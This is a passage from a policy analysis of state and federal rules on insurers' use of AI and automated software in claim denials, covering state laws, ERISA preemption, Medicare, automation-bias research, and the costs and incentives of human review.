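Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas passed laws on insurers' use of AI in 2025, according to the American Medical Association's *State Legislative Activity* (2025). More states followed in 2026, and Becker's Payer Issues' *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* (2026) gives the effective dates of most of those laws. The table omits the three laws described above. Administrative denials are refusals for reasons other than medical need, such as an exclusion or missing paperwork.

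| Law | Effective date | Main requirement | Claims after care? | Administrative denials? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona HB 2175 | Passed in 2025 | A medical director individually reviews each medical denial | Yes | No |
| Nebraska LB 77 | Passed in 2025 | AI cannot be the sole basis for a medical denial; insurers disclose its use | Unclear | No |
| Maryland HB 820 | October 1, 2025 | Individual facts, accuracy reviews, and reports on AI-assisted denials | Probably | Probably not |
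| Maryland HB 1563 | June 1, 2026 | Regulator can investigate patterns of emergency denials | Yes | Probably not |
| Washington SB 5395 | June 11, 2026 | A licensed professional makes medical denials; insurers report AI's role | No | No |
| Indiana HB 1271 | July 1, 2026 | Limits on automated downcoding | Yes | Downcoding only |
| Iowa HF 2635 | July 1, 2026 | AI cannot be the sole basis for a medical denial | No | No |
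| Alabama SB 63 | October 1, 2026 | Individual facts, disclosure, and yearly certification | No | No |
| Georgia SB 444 | January 1, 2027 | A clinical peer takes part before AI issues a denial | Unclear | Unclear |
| Utah SB 319 | January 1, 2027 | Independent medical judgment, and public disclosure of AI use | No | No |
| Illinois SB 3114 | January 1, 2028 | A person makes or reviews each downcoding decision | Yes | Downcoding only |

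The laws in Washington, Iowa, Alabama and Utah govern prior authorization. They could help a patient who needs approval for rehabilitation after an emergency, but not one whose plan has refused to pay the emergency bill. The scope of Georgia's law is less certain. *States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare* (Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan, 2026) describes it as covering prior authorization, while *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (National Law Review, 2026) refers more generally to utilization review, which can include reviews after care.

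Arizona's law fits emergency claims well. Before a plan denies a claim as medically unnecessary, its medical director must review the denial individually and use independent judgment, without relying solely on a recommendation from any other source. Earlier versions of the bill addressed AI directly, but the final rule applies whether the recommendation came from a language model, a list of codes or a nurse. An insurer therefore can't avoid the rule by arguing that its tool isn't AI.

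Washington State requires insurers to report each year the percentage of their prior authorization denials made with the help of AI. They must also tell the patient and provider the credentials of the professional who oversaw a denial. The same percentage for emergency claims would help show how often software contributes to unpaid emergency bills, but the law does not require insurers to report it.

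Bills in New Hampshire and Louisiana died, and as of July 2026 one in Pennsylvania had stalled and one in Oklahoma was still pending, according to National Law Review.

### Maryland's power to investigate emergency denials

Maryland was the first state to apply the prudent layperson standard to emergency visits, and in 2026 it considered going further. As introduced, HB 1563, *Emergency Room Services and Post–Acute Care* (Maryland General Assembly, 2026), would have barred insurers from denying a covered emergency room service solely because the patient did not have an emergency medical condition. The ban would have applied even to visits that clearly failed the prudent layperson standard.

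A Maryland House committee removed the ban and added a power to investigate, as the General Assembly's *Amendments to HB 1563* show. The state insurance commissioner can now examine a company that has issued a "pattern" of adverse decisions about emergency department services. The company must hand over all documents related to the decisions, including those held by an outside reviewer. The commissioner can also have an independent organization review the denials at the insurer's expense, according to the Maryland Insurance Administration's *Bulletin 26-14* (2026).

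The commissioner could use this power to audit a random sample of denials and estimate how many were wrong, but the law does not require random sampling or define what counts as a pattern.

Maryland insurers must also report every quarter on the number of adverse decisions, the type of service, and whether they used AI or other software. If denials for one type of service rise by at least 10% in a year, or 25% over three years, the insurer must explain the increase. Maryland law already required these reports before HB 1563, although some summaries credit them to that bill. The Maryland General Assembly's *Health Insurance* (2025), the legislative record of HB 820, shows that the earlier AI law took effect in October 2025.

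### Denials that fall outside these laws

KFF notes that laws on utilization review do not necessarily cover administrative decisions, such as whether a plan excludes a service. A rule that covers only medical denials may therefore not help an emergency patient whose plan describes the denial as an exclusion, as UMR's notices allegedly did.

California's law applies when an insurer bases a decision "in whole or in part" on medical necessity. A patient there could argue that this includes a decision that chest pain was not an emergency, however the insurer labels it, because the decision depends on the patient's symptoms. The insurer could reply that it was interpreting its emergency care benefit, not judging whether the treatment was necessary.

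Ambulance patients may have a better argument. When an insurer refuses to pay for a trip because the patient could have gone by car, it normally says that the ambulance was medically unnecessary. California's law then probably requires a licensed professional to consider the patient's circumstances. This would give some protection to ground ambulance claims, which the federal emergency rules do little to protect. It would not help when a program rejects a claim because someone reversed the codes for the trip's origin and destination.

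Older consumer laws can apply to both kinds of denial. According to KFF, all 50 states prohibit unfair or deceptive business practices, and some let consumers, not just the attorney general, sue. A notice that cites an exclusion the plan does not contain might qualify as deceptive whether or not the insurer used AI. These laws are general, though, and a patient would have to persuade a court that they cover the insurer's conduct.

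### The commissioners' model bulletin

State insurance regulators have taken a broader approach than most legislatures. In December 2023, their national association, the NAIC, adopted a model bulletin that each state can issue to its own insurers. In it, NAIC (2023) reminds insurers that existing law applies to decisions AI makes or supports, and that these decisions must not be "inaccurate, arbitrary, capricious, or unfairly discriminatory."

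The bulletin covers claims administration and payment as well as medical review, so it can apply to an administrative denial after an emergency. Under the bulletin, each insurer should have a written program for AI, with senior managers responsible for it. The insurer should test its systems, for example by comparing their results with expert review, and keep an inventory of its predictive models. The insurer should also tell affected consumers that it uses AI.

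An insurer remains responsible for the results of software it buys from another company, which would include an emergency claims list or scoring tool. The bulletin suggests that insurers' contracts include a right to audit the vendor and require the vendor to cooperate with regulators.

By May 1, 2026, 24 states and the District of Columbia had adopted the bulletin, according to NAIC (2026). California, Colorado, New York and Texas had issued their own insurance rules or guidance.

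The bulletin creates no new law, which makes it easier to adopt than a statute but also weaker. The American Medical Association points out that bulletins are not enforceable as law or regulation. A regulator can still act if software leads an insurer to violate existing rules on fair claims handling. But most of the bulletin describes what insurers "should" do, and it lets each insurer match its controls to its own assessment of the risk.

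In May 2025, Mondaq's *The Implications and Scope of the NAIC Model Bulletin* reported no apparent significant enforcement in the states that had adopted the bulletin. Regulators were still working on implementation in April 2026, according to *NAIC regulators debate the scope of AI guardrails* (Hilton, 2026). Some oversight may not be public. In Texas, for instance, information the commissioner obtains about an insurer's review criteria is confidential.

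The commissioners have also considered a model law, which would carry more weight if states enacted it. In 2025, consumer groups supported the idea and health insurers opposed it. That summer, a separate council of state legislators discussed draft legislation on AI in claims, which insurance industry representatives called premature. Their position would be stronger if insurers published evidence that existing controls prevent wrongful denials.

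### Why two members with identical cards can have different rights

ERISA overrides state laws that relate to private employers' benefit plans, except those that regulate insurance. A state can therefore control how an insurer handles claims under a fully insured plan. But ERISA does not let a state treat a self-insured plan as an insurance company, so the exception does not cover those plans. KFF concludes that ERISA would likely override state laws on the use of AI in claims review for self-insured plans.

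The usual argument for this arrangement is that an employer with workers in many states can offer one plan under one set of rules. This benefits employers and can simplify coverage for workers who move. But when Congress and the Labor Department have no rule on a subject, such as AI in claims review, the states cannot set one for most workers.

In a hypothetical case, two neighbors in California have PPO cards from the same insurer. One works for a design firm with 40 employees, which buys a fully insured plan. The other works for a retailer with 5,000 employees, which funds its own plan and pays the insurer to administer it. Both go to the emergency room with chest pain and are diagnosed with reflux, and the same program marks both claims for denial.

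| | Design firm's fully insured plan | Retailer's self-insured plan |
|---|---|---|
| Test for an emergency | Federal prudent layperson standard | Same |
| Denial based solely on diagnosis codes | Federal law forbids it | Same |
| Who makes a first denial on medical grounds | A licensed professional, who must consider individual circumstances | Depends on the plan's terms; no federal rule specific to AI |
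| Who can check the software | California regulator can inspect it | US Labor Department can investigate the plan or administrator |
| Independent review after an appeal | Usually the state process | Usually the federal process |

Both neighbors should win if their symptoms met the federal standard. California's law also gives the first neighbor the right to a review before a denial, which could prevent the bill from going unpaid. The law doesn't give the second neighbor that right, but they may receive the same review if the insurer uses one procedure for all its customers.

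The Texas code applies to insurers that issue policies in Texas, so it may not protect a Texan whose employer bought its policy in another state, even though the plan is fully insured. The code also excludes the "terms or benefits" of employee benefit plans under ERISA. That exclusion, read alone, could include fully insured employer plans, but another section applies the rules to insurers selling health policies in Texas.

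The PxDx ruling does not remove the ERISA barrier for self-insured plans, because Judge Drozd did not address whether the plaintiffs belonged to such plans.

Since October 2026, Maryland's insurance commissioner has been able to fine a third-party administrator up to $10,000 for violating any part of the state's insurance code, not just the parts written for administrators. ERISA may still prevent the state from using those fines to control how a self-insured plan reviews claims.

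Connecticut announced AI rules for its state employee health plans in September 2026 (Golvala, 2026, *CT announces AI regulations for state employee health plans*). ERISA governs private employers' plans, so it does not block these rules. The state comptroller, Sean Scanlon, wants legislators to set similar rules for all state-regulated plans, but those would also exclude private employers' self-funded plans.

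### What federal rules require of employer plans

According to KFF, as of May 2026 the Labor Department had issued no guidance or regulation on what ERISA's "full and fair review" means when a plan uses AI. The existing appeal rules still apply, and the department's case against UMR showed that it can challenge automated denials without a rule on AI. But the case ended in a settlement, so it gave other administrators no court ruling on the limits of automated denials.

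ERISA's fiduciary rules require employers to monitor the companies that administer their plans, so in principle an employer should notice if its administrator denies emergency claims based on a list of codes. But KFF reports that courts and regulators have rarely applied these duties to employer health plans and that, at the time of its report, members had not succeeded in suing employers for breaching these duties.

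Many insurers pledged in 2025 to have medical professionals review prior authorization denials that involve clinical issues. The pledge is voluntary and does not cover emergency claims reviewed after treatment.

A federal rule against discrimination may apply more broadly. The California Department of Insurance's *Use of Artificial Intelligence, Algorithms and Other Software Tools in Utilization Management* (2025) explains that a 2024 regulation under the Affordable Care Act covers tools that support decisions about care, including tools used in utilization review. Covered companies must look for and reduce the risk that their tools discriminate by race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability.

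The regulation covers all the operations of a company that works mainly in health care if any part of the company receives federal funds, so it could apply when an insurer administers a self-insured plan. But it addresses discrimination rather than accuracy in general, so a program that wrongly refused reflux patients' claims at the same rate whatever their race or sex might comply.

### Medicare's rules and its own AI pilot

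Medicare has more specific rules than employer coverage does. A Medicare Advantage insurer cannot decide medical necessity with an algorithm that ignores the patient's individual circumstances, according to KFF, and a health professional must review medical denials. The insurer may use AI to assist, so a prediction about a nursing-home patient can inform the review but cannot replace an assessment of what that patient needs.

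Several state laws, including Alabama's, copy these requirements. The federal government has not expanded them. In 2024 it proposed further rules on bias in Medicare Advantage insurers' AI, but the Trump administration did not finalize them. RISE reports that the final Medicare Advantage rule for 2026 left additional AI limits to future rulemaking.

Traditional Medicare is testing AI in its own reviews through the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, in which technology companies help decide prior authorization requests for selected services in six states. The government planned to launch the model on January 1, 2026, according to the National Health Law Program's *Federal AI Policy Threatens Prior Authorization Reform*, and KFF described it in May as a test in progress.

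Supporters of the WISeR pilot can argue that Medicare pays for some services patients do not need and that AI could identify those services faster. The American Medical Association has criticized the pilot, and members of both houses of Congress have introduced bills to stop it. The National Health Law Program fears that vendors will present their tools as the federally accepted standard, making it harder for states to regulate them.

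The pilot covers planned services, so its denial rate would not show how accurately software evaluates emergency claims. It could still produce useful evidence if Medicare published how many denials patients appealed and how many auditors found to be wrong in a random sample. Outsiders have had trouble learning how the tools work, and KFF reports that attempts to get this information have led to lawsuits.

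### The effort to override state AI laws

In 2025, congressional Republicans tried to ban state regulation of AI for ten years, but the ban was dropped from that year's budget law. By November they were trying again to block states from enforcing their AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*).

In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order setting up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy. The order did not cancel any state law, and the National Health Law Program argues that an executive order cannot do so. Removing California's or Texas's rules would require Congress to pass a law overriding them or a court to find them invalid.

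The administration later proposed a framework for such a law, asking Congress to override "cumbersome" state AI laws but keep general state laws that prevent fraud and protect consumers. The framework includes no recommendation about insurance claims. An insurer could argue that requiring a doctor to review denials is a burden on AI, and a state could reply that the requirement is ordinary consumer protection.

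Supporters of a national standard reasonably object that an insurer operating in Alabama, California, Colorado and Washington has to meet different disclosure, testing and reporting requirements in each state. A single rule could be cheaper to follow and easier for patients to understand. The administration also argues that conflicting state rules make the US less competitive in AI.

Opponents reply that few federal protections exist to replace the state laws. The National Health Law Program argues that states have acted because there is no enforceable federal framework, and that the threat of lawsuits could push states toward weaker rules. Insurers already follow different state rules on many other subjects, so differences between states do not by themselves justify removing these protections.

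Congress has considered several proposals to override state AI laws. In June 2026, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft that would override some of these laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft would also require twice-yearly audits of leading AI developers. Labor unions and consumer advocates objected, and House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

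That draft might not have affected most of the insurance laws. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) describes it as overriding state laws on AI development, whereas Arizona's requirement that a medical director review denials regulates how insurers handle claims. Rules on testing a model for accuracy could be harder to classify, especially when the insurer develops the model itself.

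A Senate draft bill in September went further in regulating developers. It would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). It was one of dozens of AI proposals before Congress (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). None was law yet, and states were still preparing to put new insurance rules into effect in January 2027.

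For the two California neighbors, the content of a federal law would matter more than its national reach. Congress could give both the right to have a qualified reviewer consider their symptoms, a right California cannot give the retailer's employee. If Congress overrode the state's rule without replacing it, the design firm's employee would lose that protection and the retailer's employee would gain nothing.

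## Which safeguards would prevent wrongful denials?

Most of the new state laws rely on a person to approve each medical denial. Whether this would help the chest-pain patient depends on what the reviewer reads and how easily they can disagree with the software.

### Do human reviewers catch the software's mistakes?

In KFF Health News' *Red and Blue States Alike Want To Limit AI in Insurance*, Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, objects that most of the state bills he has seen require a person to sign off but do not specify what that means. He adds that people tend to get lazy over time and approve whatever the computer suggests. Psychologists call this automation bias.

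The best measurements of automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion even when it is wrong, come from medical diagnosis rather than claims review. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The AI was simulated and often wrong, so a real product might mislead doctors less.

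Training doctors to question AI does not seem to stop its errors from misleading them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on using and questioning AI. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers put errors into three of the six recommendations. That group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. Because the group's other three recommendations had no added errors, the loss on the affected cases was probably larger than the averages suggest. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

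AI advice can still help on balance. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions, then saw an AI's answer with its sources and could change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But in 17 of the 48 decisions where the physician was initially right and the AI was wrong, the physician gave up the right answer. Physicians who thought a source supported the AI's wrong answer kept their own in only 8 of 23 decisions, compared with 23 of 25 when no source seemed to support it. A recommended denial that quotes the plan's policy could be similarly persuasive.

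Other experiments found smaller effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged tissue samples, and wrong AI advice overturned a correct judgment in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting errors worse. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists' accuracy fell after AI advice in 32 of 5,264 observations. The software was wrong only 120 times, so the pathologists had few chances to accept a mistake.

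None of these doctors were reviewing claims for an insurer. Schwarcz (2026) points out in *Distributing Risk in an Age of AI* that claims reviewers also have targets for how many files they finish, and that overriding a recommendation takes more work than accepting it.

### What would careful review cost?

Suppose software proposes 10,000 denials, and a reviewer costs the plan $150 an hour:

| | One minute each | Ten minutes each |
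|---|---|---|
| Staff time | 167 hours | 1,667 hours |
| Weeks of work for one full-time reviewer | About 4 | About 42 |
| Total cost | $25,000 | $250,000 |
| Cost per denial | $2.50 | $25 |

In the earlier example of an $8,000 hospital bill, a wrongful refusal cost the patient $5,836. At that rate, the ten-minute reviews would save patients more than they cost if they corrected 43 of the 10,000 denials. But the plan would pay for the reviews and owe another $1,836 for each denial it corrected.

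Plans could not afford a ten-minute review of every denial. HealthCare.gov insurers issued about 85 million in-network denials in 2024, and reviewing them all would take some 6,800 full-time reviewers and cost more than $2 billion a year. Reviewing only the roughly 5% that insurers attributed to medical necessity would take about 340 reviewers. Limiting the requirement to medical denials makes it affordable, but lets a plan avoid review by classifying a denial as a coverage exclusion.

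Schwarcz argues that rules cannot directly require a person to think, so they must rely on signs of thinking, each of which a plan can fake. Reviewers can wait out a minimum review time or open a file without reading it. If reviewers rarely overrule the software, it may be accurate, or they may be rubber-stamping its decisions. California at least lists what a reviewer must consider, but has no way to tell whether the reviewer considered it.

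Schwarcz notes that the federal rule requiring professional review of Medicare Advantage denials does not define an adequate review, and thinks that even the 1.2-second reviews reported at Cigna might technically comply.

A plan or regulator could test reviewers by mixing in proposed denials that independent doctors have already judged to be wrong. A reviewer who approved most of these denials would not be catching mistakes, however long each review took. The test cases would cost money to prepare and would have to look like ordinary claims so that reviewers could not spot them.

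### Letting software approve claims but not deny them

Human review takes less work if software can pay the straightforward claims by itself. In an earlier example, a plan received 1,000 emergency claims, 950 of them valid, and used a program that was right 90% of the time. When the program decided every claim, it wrongly denied 95. If it can approve claims but not deny them, it pays 860, including 5 the plan could have refused, and sends the other 140 to reviewers. At ten minutes each, the reviews take about 23 hours.

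If the reviewers accepted the program's mistakes as often as the physicians did in the study by Chanda and colleagues, about 34 wrongful denials would remain. Mello and colleagues want insurers to attest that they use AI only for straightforward approvals, and that a professional assesses harder cases without an AI summary or a recommended denial. They acknowledge that this would save less time.

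Even without a summary, reviewers would know that the software had declined to approve every file they received. In this example, 95 of the 140 files are valid claims, so a reviewer who assumed that most were invalid would be wrong. The plan could add some randomly chosen claims that the software had approved, so that reviewers could infer less from receiving a file, but each one would add ten minutes of review.

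Approve-only software already exists in other kinds of insurance. According to Schwarcz, the online insurer Lemonade reported that about 55% of its claim approvals were fully automated by the end of 2025. A health plan could still undermine the safeguard by setting the software to approve very few claims and giving reviewers too little time for the rest. Providers could also exploit the software by learning which codes lead to automatic payment.

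### Which claims should go to a person?

A plan can instead have software estimate how likely each claim is to be valid, and refer the doubtful ones to a reviewer. If a review costs *c* and the plan would otherwise pay *V*, the review saves the plan money only if the chance that the claim is invalid exceeds *c*/*V*, assuming the reviewer decides correctly. For a $50 review, including the cost of getting the records, that threshold is 1% for a $5,000 payment and 25% for a $200 payment. A plan that followed this rule would pay most small claims without review.

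The method works only if the software's estimates of its own certainty are accurate. The language models in the Korean study often approved patients whose records were too incomplete for a decision, and a model that was equally overconfident about denials would refer too few of them. Regulators could check the estimates against independent reviews, which should find that about 90% of the claims rated as 90% likely to be valid are valid.

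Insurers already commonly use referral. Chen and colleagues simulated a workflow in which a nurse can approve a request, ask for more information or pass it to a physician, who can call the patient's doctor. UnitedHealth describes a similar division between its care coordinators and medical directors, but people can still disagree about whether a prediction influenced the referrals, as the nH Predict lawsuits show. Referral also delays payment, so patients may receive bills while they wait.

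### Using triage notes instead of final diagnoses

These designs don't help much if the reviewer sees only the code for acid reflux. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) found in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, but information about the patient's context did. For an emergency claim, the most useful context is what the patient reported on arrival.

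Obtaining and reading the notes for every claim would be expensive, but a plan could start with the triage level that staff record when a patient arrives. In the national data that Giannouchos and colleagues cite, staff rated about 72% of visits with a recorded level as more urgent than "semiurgent." A plan that automatically paid for those visits would have to read the notes for only 2,800 of every 10,000 visits, which would take about 467 hours at ten minutes each. The claim would have to include the triage level, and a low level alone could not justify a denial.

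Hospitals would then have a reason to assign higher levels, so the plan would need to audit some of the visits it paid automatically. A plan could also obtain the notes but use software that extracts only a pain score and omits what the patient feared. Optum's tool already considers the reason for the visit, but it works from a code and sets only the payment level.

### Reasons and records

A specific reason for a denial helps the patient choose evidence for an appeal. An insurer could write, for example, "We found no record of chest pain," and the patient could reply with triage notes that record it. A few sentences take little time or money to write, especially with a language model, but the model could produce a plausible reason for a decision that someone else made on other grounds.

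Explanations of AI advice may not help reviewers as much. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarizes a randomized study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, even when it came with visual explanations.

Logs are more useful for finding patterns. A log could store what the software recommended, which documents the reviewer opened and for how long, and what the reviewer changed. Plans already keep much of this information, so storing it should be cheap. Colorado will require audit logs from January 2027, though not necessarily with these details. Schwarcz warns that AI can write the reviewer's notes too, so a regulator would still have to compare a random sample of logs with the medical records.

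Regulators have also tried public reporting. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* describes a federal rule that makes Medicare Advantage, Medicaid and federal marketplace insurers publish their rates of denials and successful appeals. The first published denial rates ranged from 2% to 25% (Hughes, 2026, *Prior authorization denials vary widely among insurers, first-of-its-kind data shows*). But the rule covers only prior authorization and combines all medical services, so it provides no information about denied emergency claims.

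### Penalties for reversed denials

Since a plan that loses an appeal usually owes nothing extra, a penalty for each reversal would make wrongful denials more expensive, but the right amount depends on how many of them patients get reversed. Suppose a wrongful denial saves the plan an amount *B*, and patients reverse a share *q* of such denials. A penalty *P* removes the average gain when *P* = *B*(1 − *q*)/*q*. In the $8,000 example, the plan saved $1,836:

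| Share of wrongful denials reversed | Penalty needed per reversal |
|---|---|
| 1% | $181,764 |
| 20% | $7,344 |
| 50% | $1,836 |

If appeal rates are as low as in the marketplace data, the penalty would have to be very large. A regulator could use a smaller one by auditing a random sample of denials and charging the plan for the estimated number of wrongful denials, including those nobody appealed.

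Penalties for reversals in internal appeals could backfire, because a plan could avoid them by upholding its own denials. Counting only reversals by external reviewers is safer, though a plan might then pay strong claims just before the reviewer decides. Plaintiffs suing UnitedHealth over nH Predict allege that the company did something similar in Medicare appeals.

The nearest existing equivalent is state law on insurance "bad faith," which lets some customers recover more than the unpaid claim. Almost every state requires customers to show that the denial was wrong. Schwarcz wants courts to give more weight to how the insurer reached its decision, and to treat automated denials without meaningful human oversight as strong evidence of bad faith. He acknowledges that this could raise the cost of insurance and lead to more lawsuits.

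Bad-faith law does not help the more than 150 million people in employer plans under ERISA. *How a 1974 Law Made AI-Powered Insurance Denials All But Impossible to Fight*, by the advocacy group Roosevelt Forward, describes a patient who could not afford injections his insurer had refused to cover. He had surgery instead, and the insurer reversed its decision soon afterwards. Under ERISA, a successful lawsuit would have won him only approval for injections he no longer needed. Congress would have to change the remedies available to people in employer plans.

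### The insurers' case for automation

Insurers emphasize speed. UnitedHealthcare's chief executive told investors that the company processes about half of its electronic prior authorization requests in real time (Managed Healthcare Executive, 2026). Patients benefit from this speed when requests are approved. Software also applies the same rule to every claim, and it can compare thousands of bills to find fraud that a person reading one file would miss. If plans had to replace it with staff, members would eventually pay higher premiums.

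Human review can also make some decisions worse. Schwarcz cites research showing that people working with AI are often less accurate than the AI alone, because they reject some of its correct answers. He thinks AI may be more reliable than people when there is a clear right answer and plenty of past data, as in some fraud detection. That argument is strong for detecting a duplicate ambulance bill but weak for judging a chest pain claim, because past denials may be wrong and the codes omit much of the evidence.

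Companies also say they supervise their tools. At UnitedHealth, a review board that includes clinicians and scientists checks whether the company's AI models are accurate and fair, according to Vollers. Cigna's chief executive, David Cordani, told Congress that AI is "never used for a denial," but Cigna does not consider PxDx to be AI, so his statement may not apply to it.

### What happened after the 2025 pledge?

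On June 23, 2025, CMS (2025) announced that health insurers had pledged six reforms to prior authorization. Under one of them, a licensed and qualified clinician reviews every prior authorization denial based on medical necessity. AHIP (2025), the insurers' trade group, called this "a standard already in place," so by its account this commitment required no change from participating companies.

A year later, AHIP and BCBSA gave state regulators a progress report, *Prior Authorization Industry Initiative* (2026). Its heading for this commitment includes the words "AI Limited to Approvals," but the commitment itself does not mention AI. The report estimates that insurers' changes will reduce prior authorizations by about 11% in 2026. It does not state how long clinicians spent on reviews or how often they rejected a proposed denial.

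KFF Health News' *Insurers Hedge on Trump-Backed Pledge To Improve Denials Process* (2026) found that the public dashboards the government had suggested did not exist. Eight insurers that had signed the pledge did not join an April 2026 update on electronic requests, although one later said it would. Heath's *Few payers are ready for looming electronic prior authorization deadline* (2026) reported in November that most insurers were still struggling to connect their systems before the January 1 federal deadline. Axios' *Prior authorizations fell after insurer pledges* (2026) described an Aetna survey in which only 36% of providers believed insurers keep their promises.

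The pledge also leaves insurers free to refuse payment after approving care. Jocelyn Austin, a New York patient, had her insurer's approval for inpatient addiction treatment but later received a bill for more than $12,000. The insurer told KFF Health News that the care did not match what it had approved and that the records did not support the bill.

In October 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta and other employers made a similar pledge for their self-funded plans, according to *5 major companies pledge faster, electronic prior authorizations* (LaPointe, 2026). This shows that large employers can change their plans' procedures without waiting for Congress, but the pledge too concerns prior authorization, not emergency claims. An employer could help the chest-pain patient more by requiring its administrator to read the triage notes before denying an emergency claim.

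### What happens when both sides use AI?

KFF describes how hospitals use AI to write up visits and choose billing codes. Insurers use it to check the results, and Mello and colleagues call this an "arms race." For the chest-pain patient, a tool that records every symptom could provide evidence that a short note leaves out, but it could also make a minor visit look more serious. If insurers responded by distrusting detailed notes, patients with real emergencies would lose some of the benefit.

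Small differences in paperwork could also matter more. For example, the letters in *AI-Generated Prior Authorization Letters* often lacked billing codes, and an insurer's software might reject such a letter before anyone read its medical argument.

AI could make appeals much more common. If patients appealed 0.3% of a health plan's 10,000 denials, the plan would have 30 appeals to decide, or 15 hours of work at half an hour each. If AI raised the rate to 10%, the plan would have 1,000 appeals and 500 hours of work. Careless denials would then create more work for the plan, so a smaller penalty would be enough to discourage them. Weak appeals would also increase, and could delay decisions for patients with strong ones.

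Some hospitals may use AI to choose which denials to appeal. Mello and colleagues warn that a tool trained on an insurer's past behavior could reward the insurer for routinely rejecting appeals. If an insurer always rejected appeals over reflux visits, the tool would advise hospitals to stop appealing those denials, even when the patients' symptoms met the legal standard.

Some companies sell systems that let hospitals and insurers share data and decision rules. For example, a hospital and a plan could agree that the plan will automatically pay for any visit in which a patient reports chest pain and staff perform a heart test. Both would save the cost of disputing those claims. A person would still need to read the notes for patients with less common symptoms.
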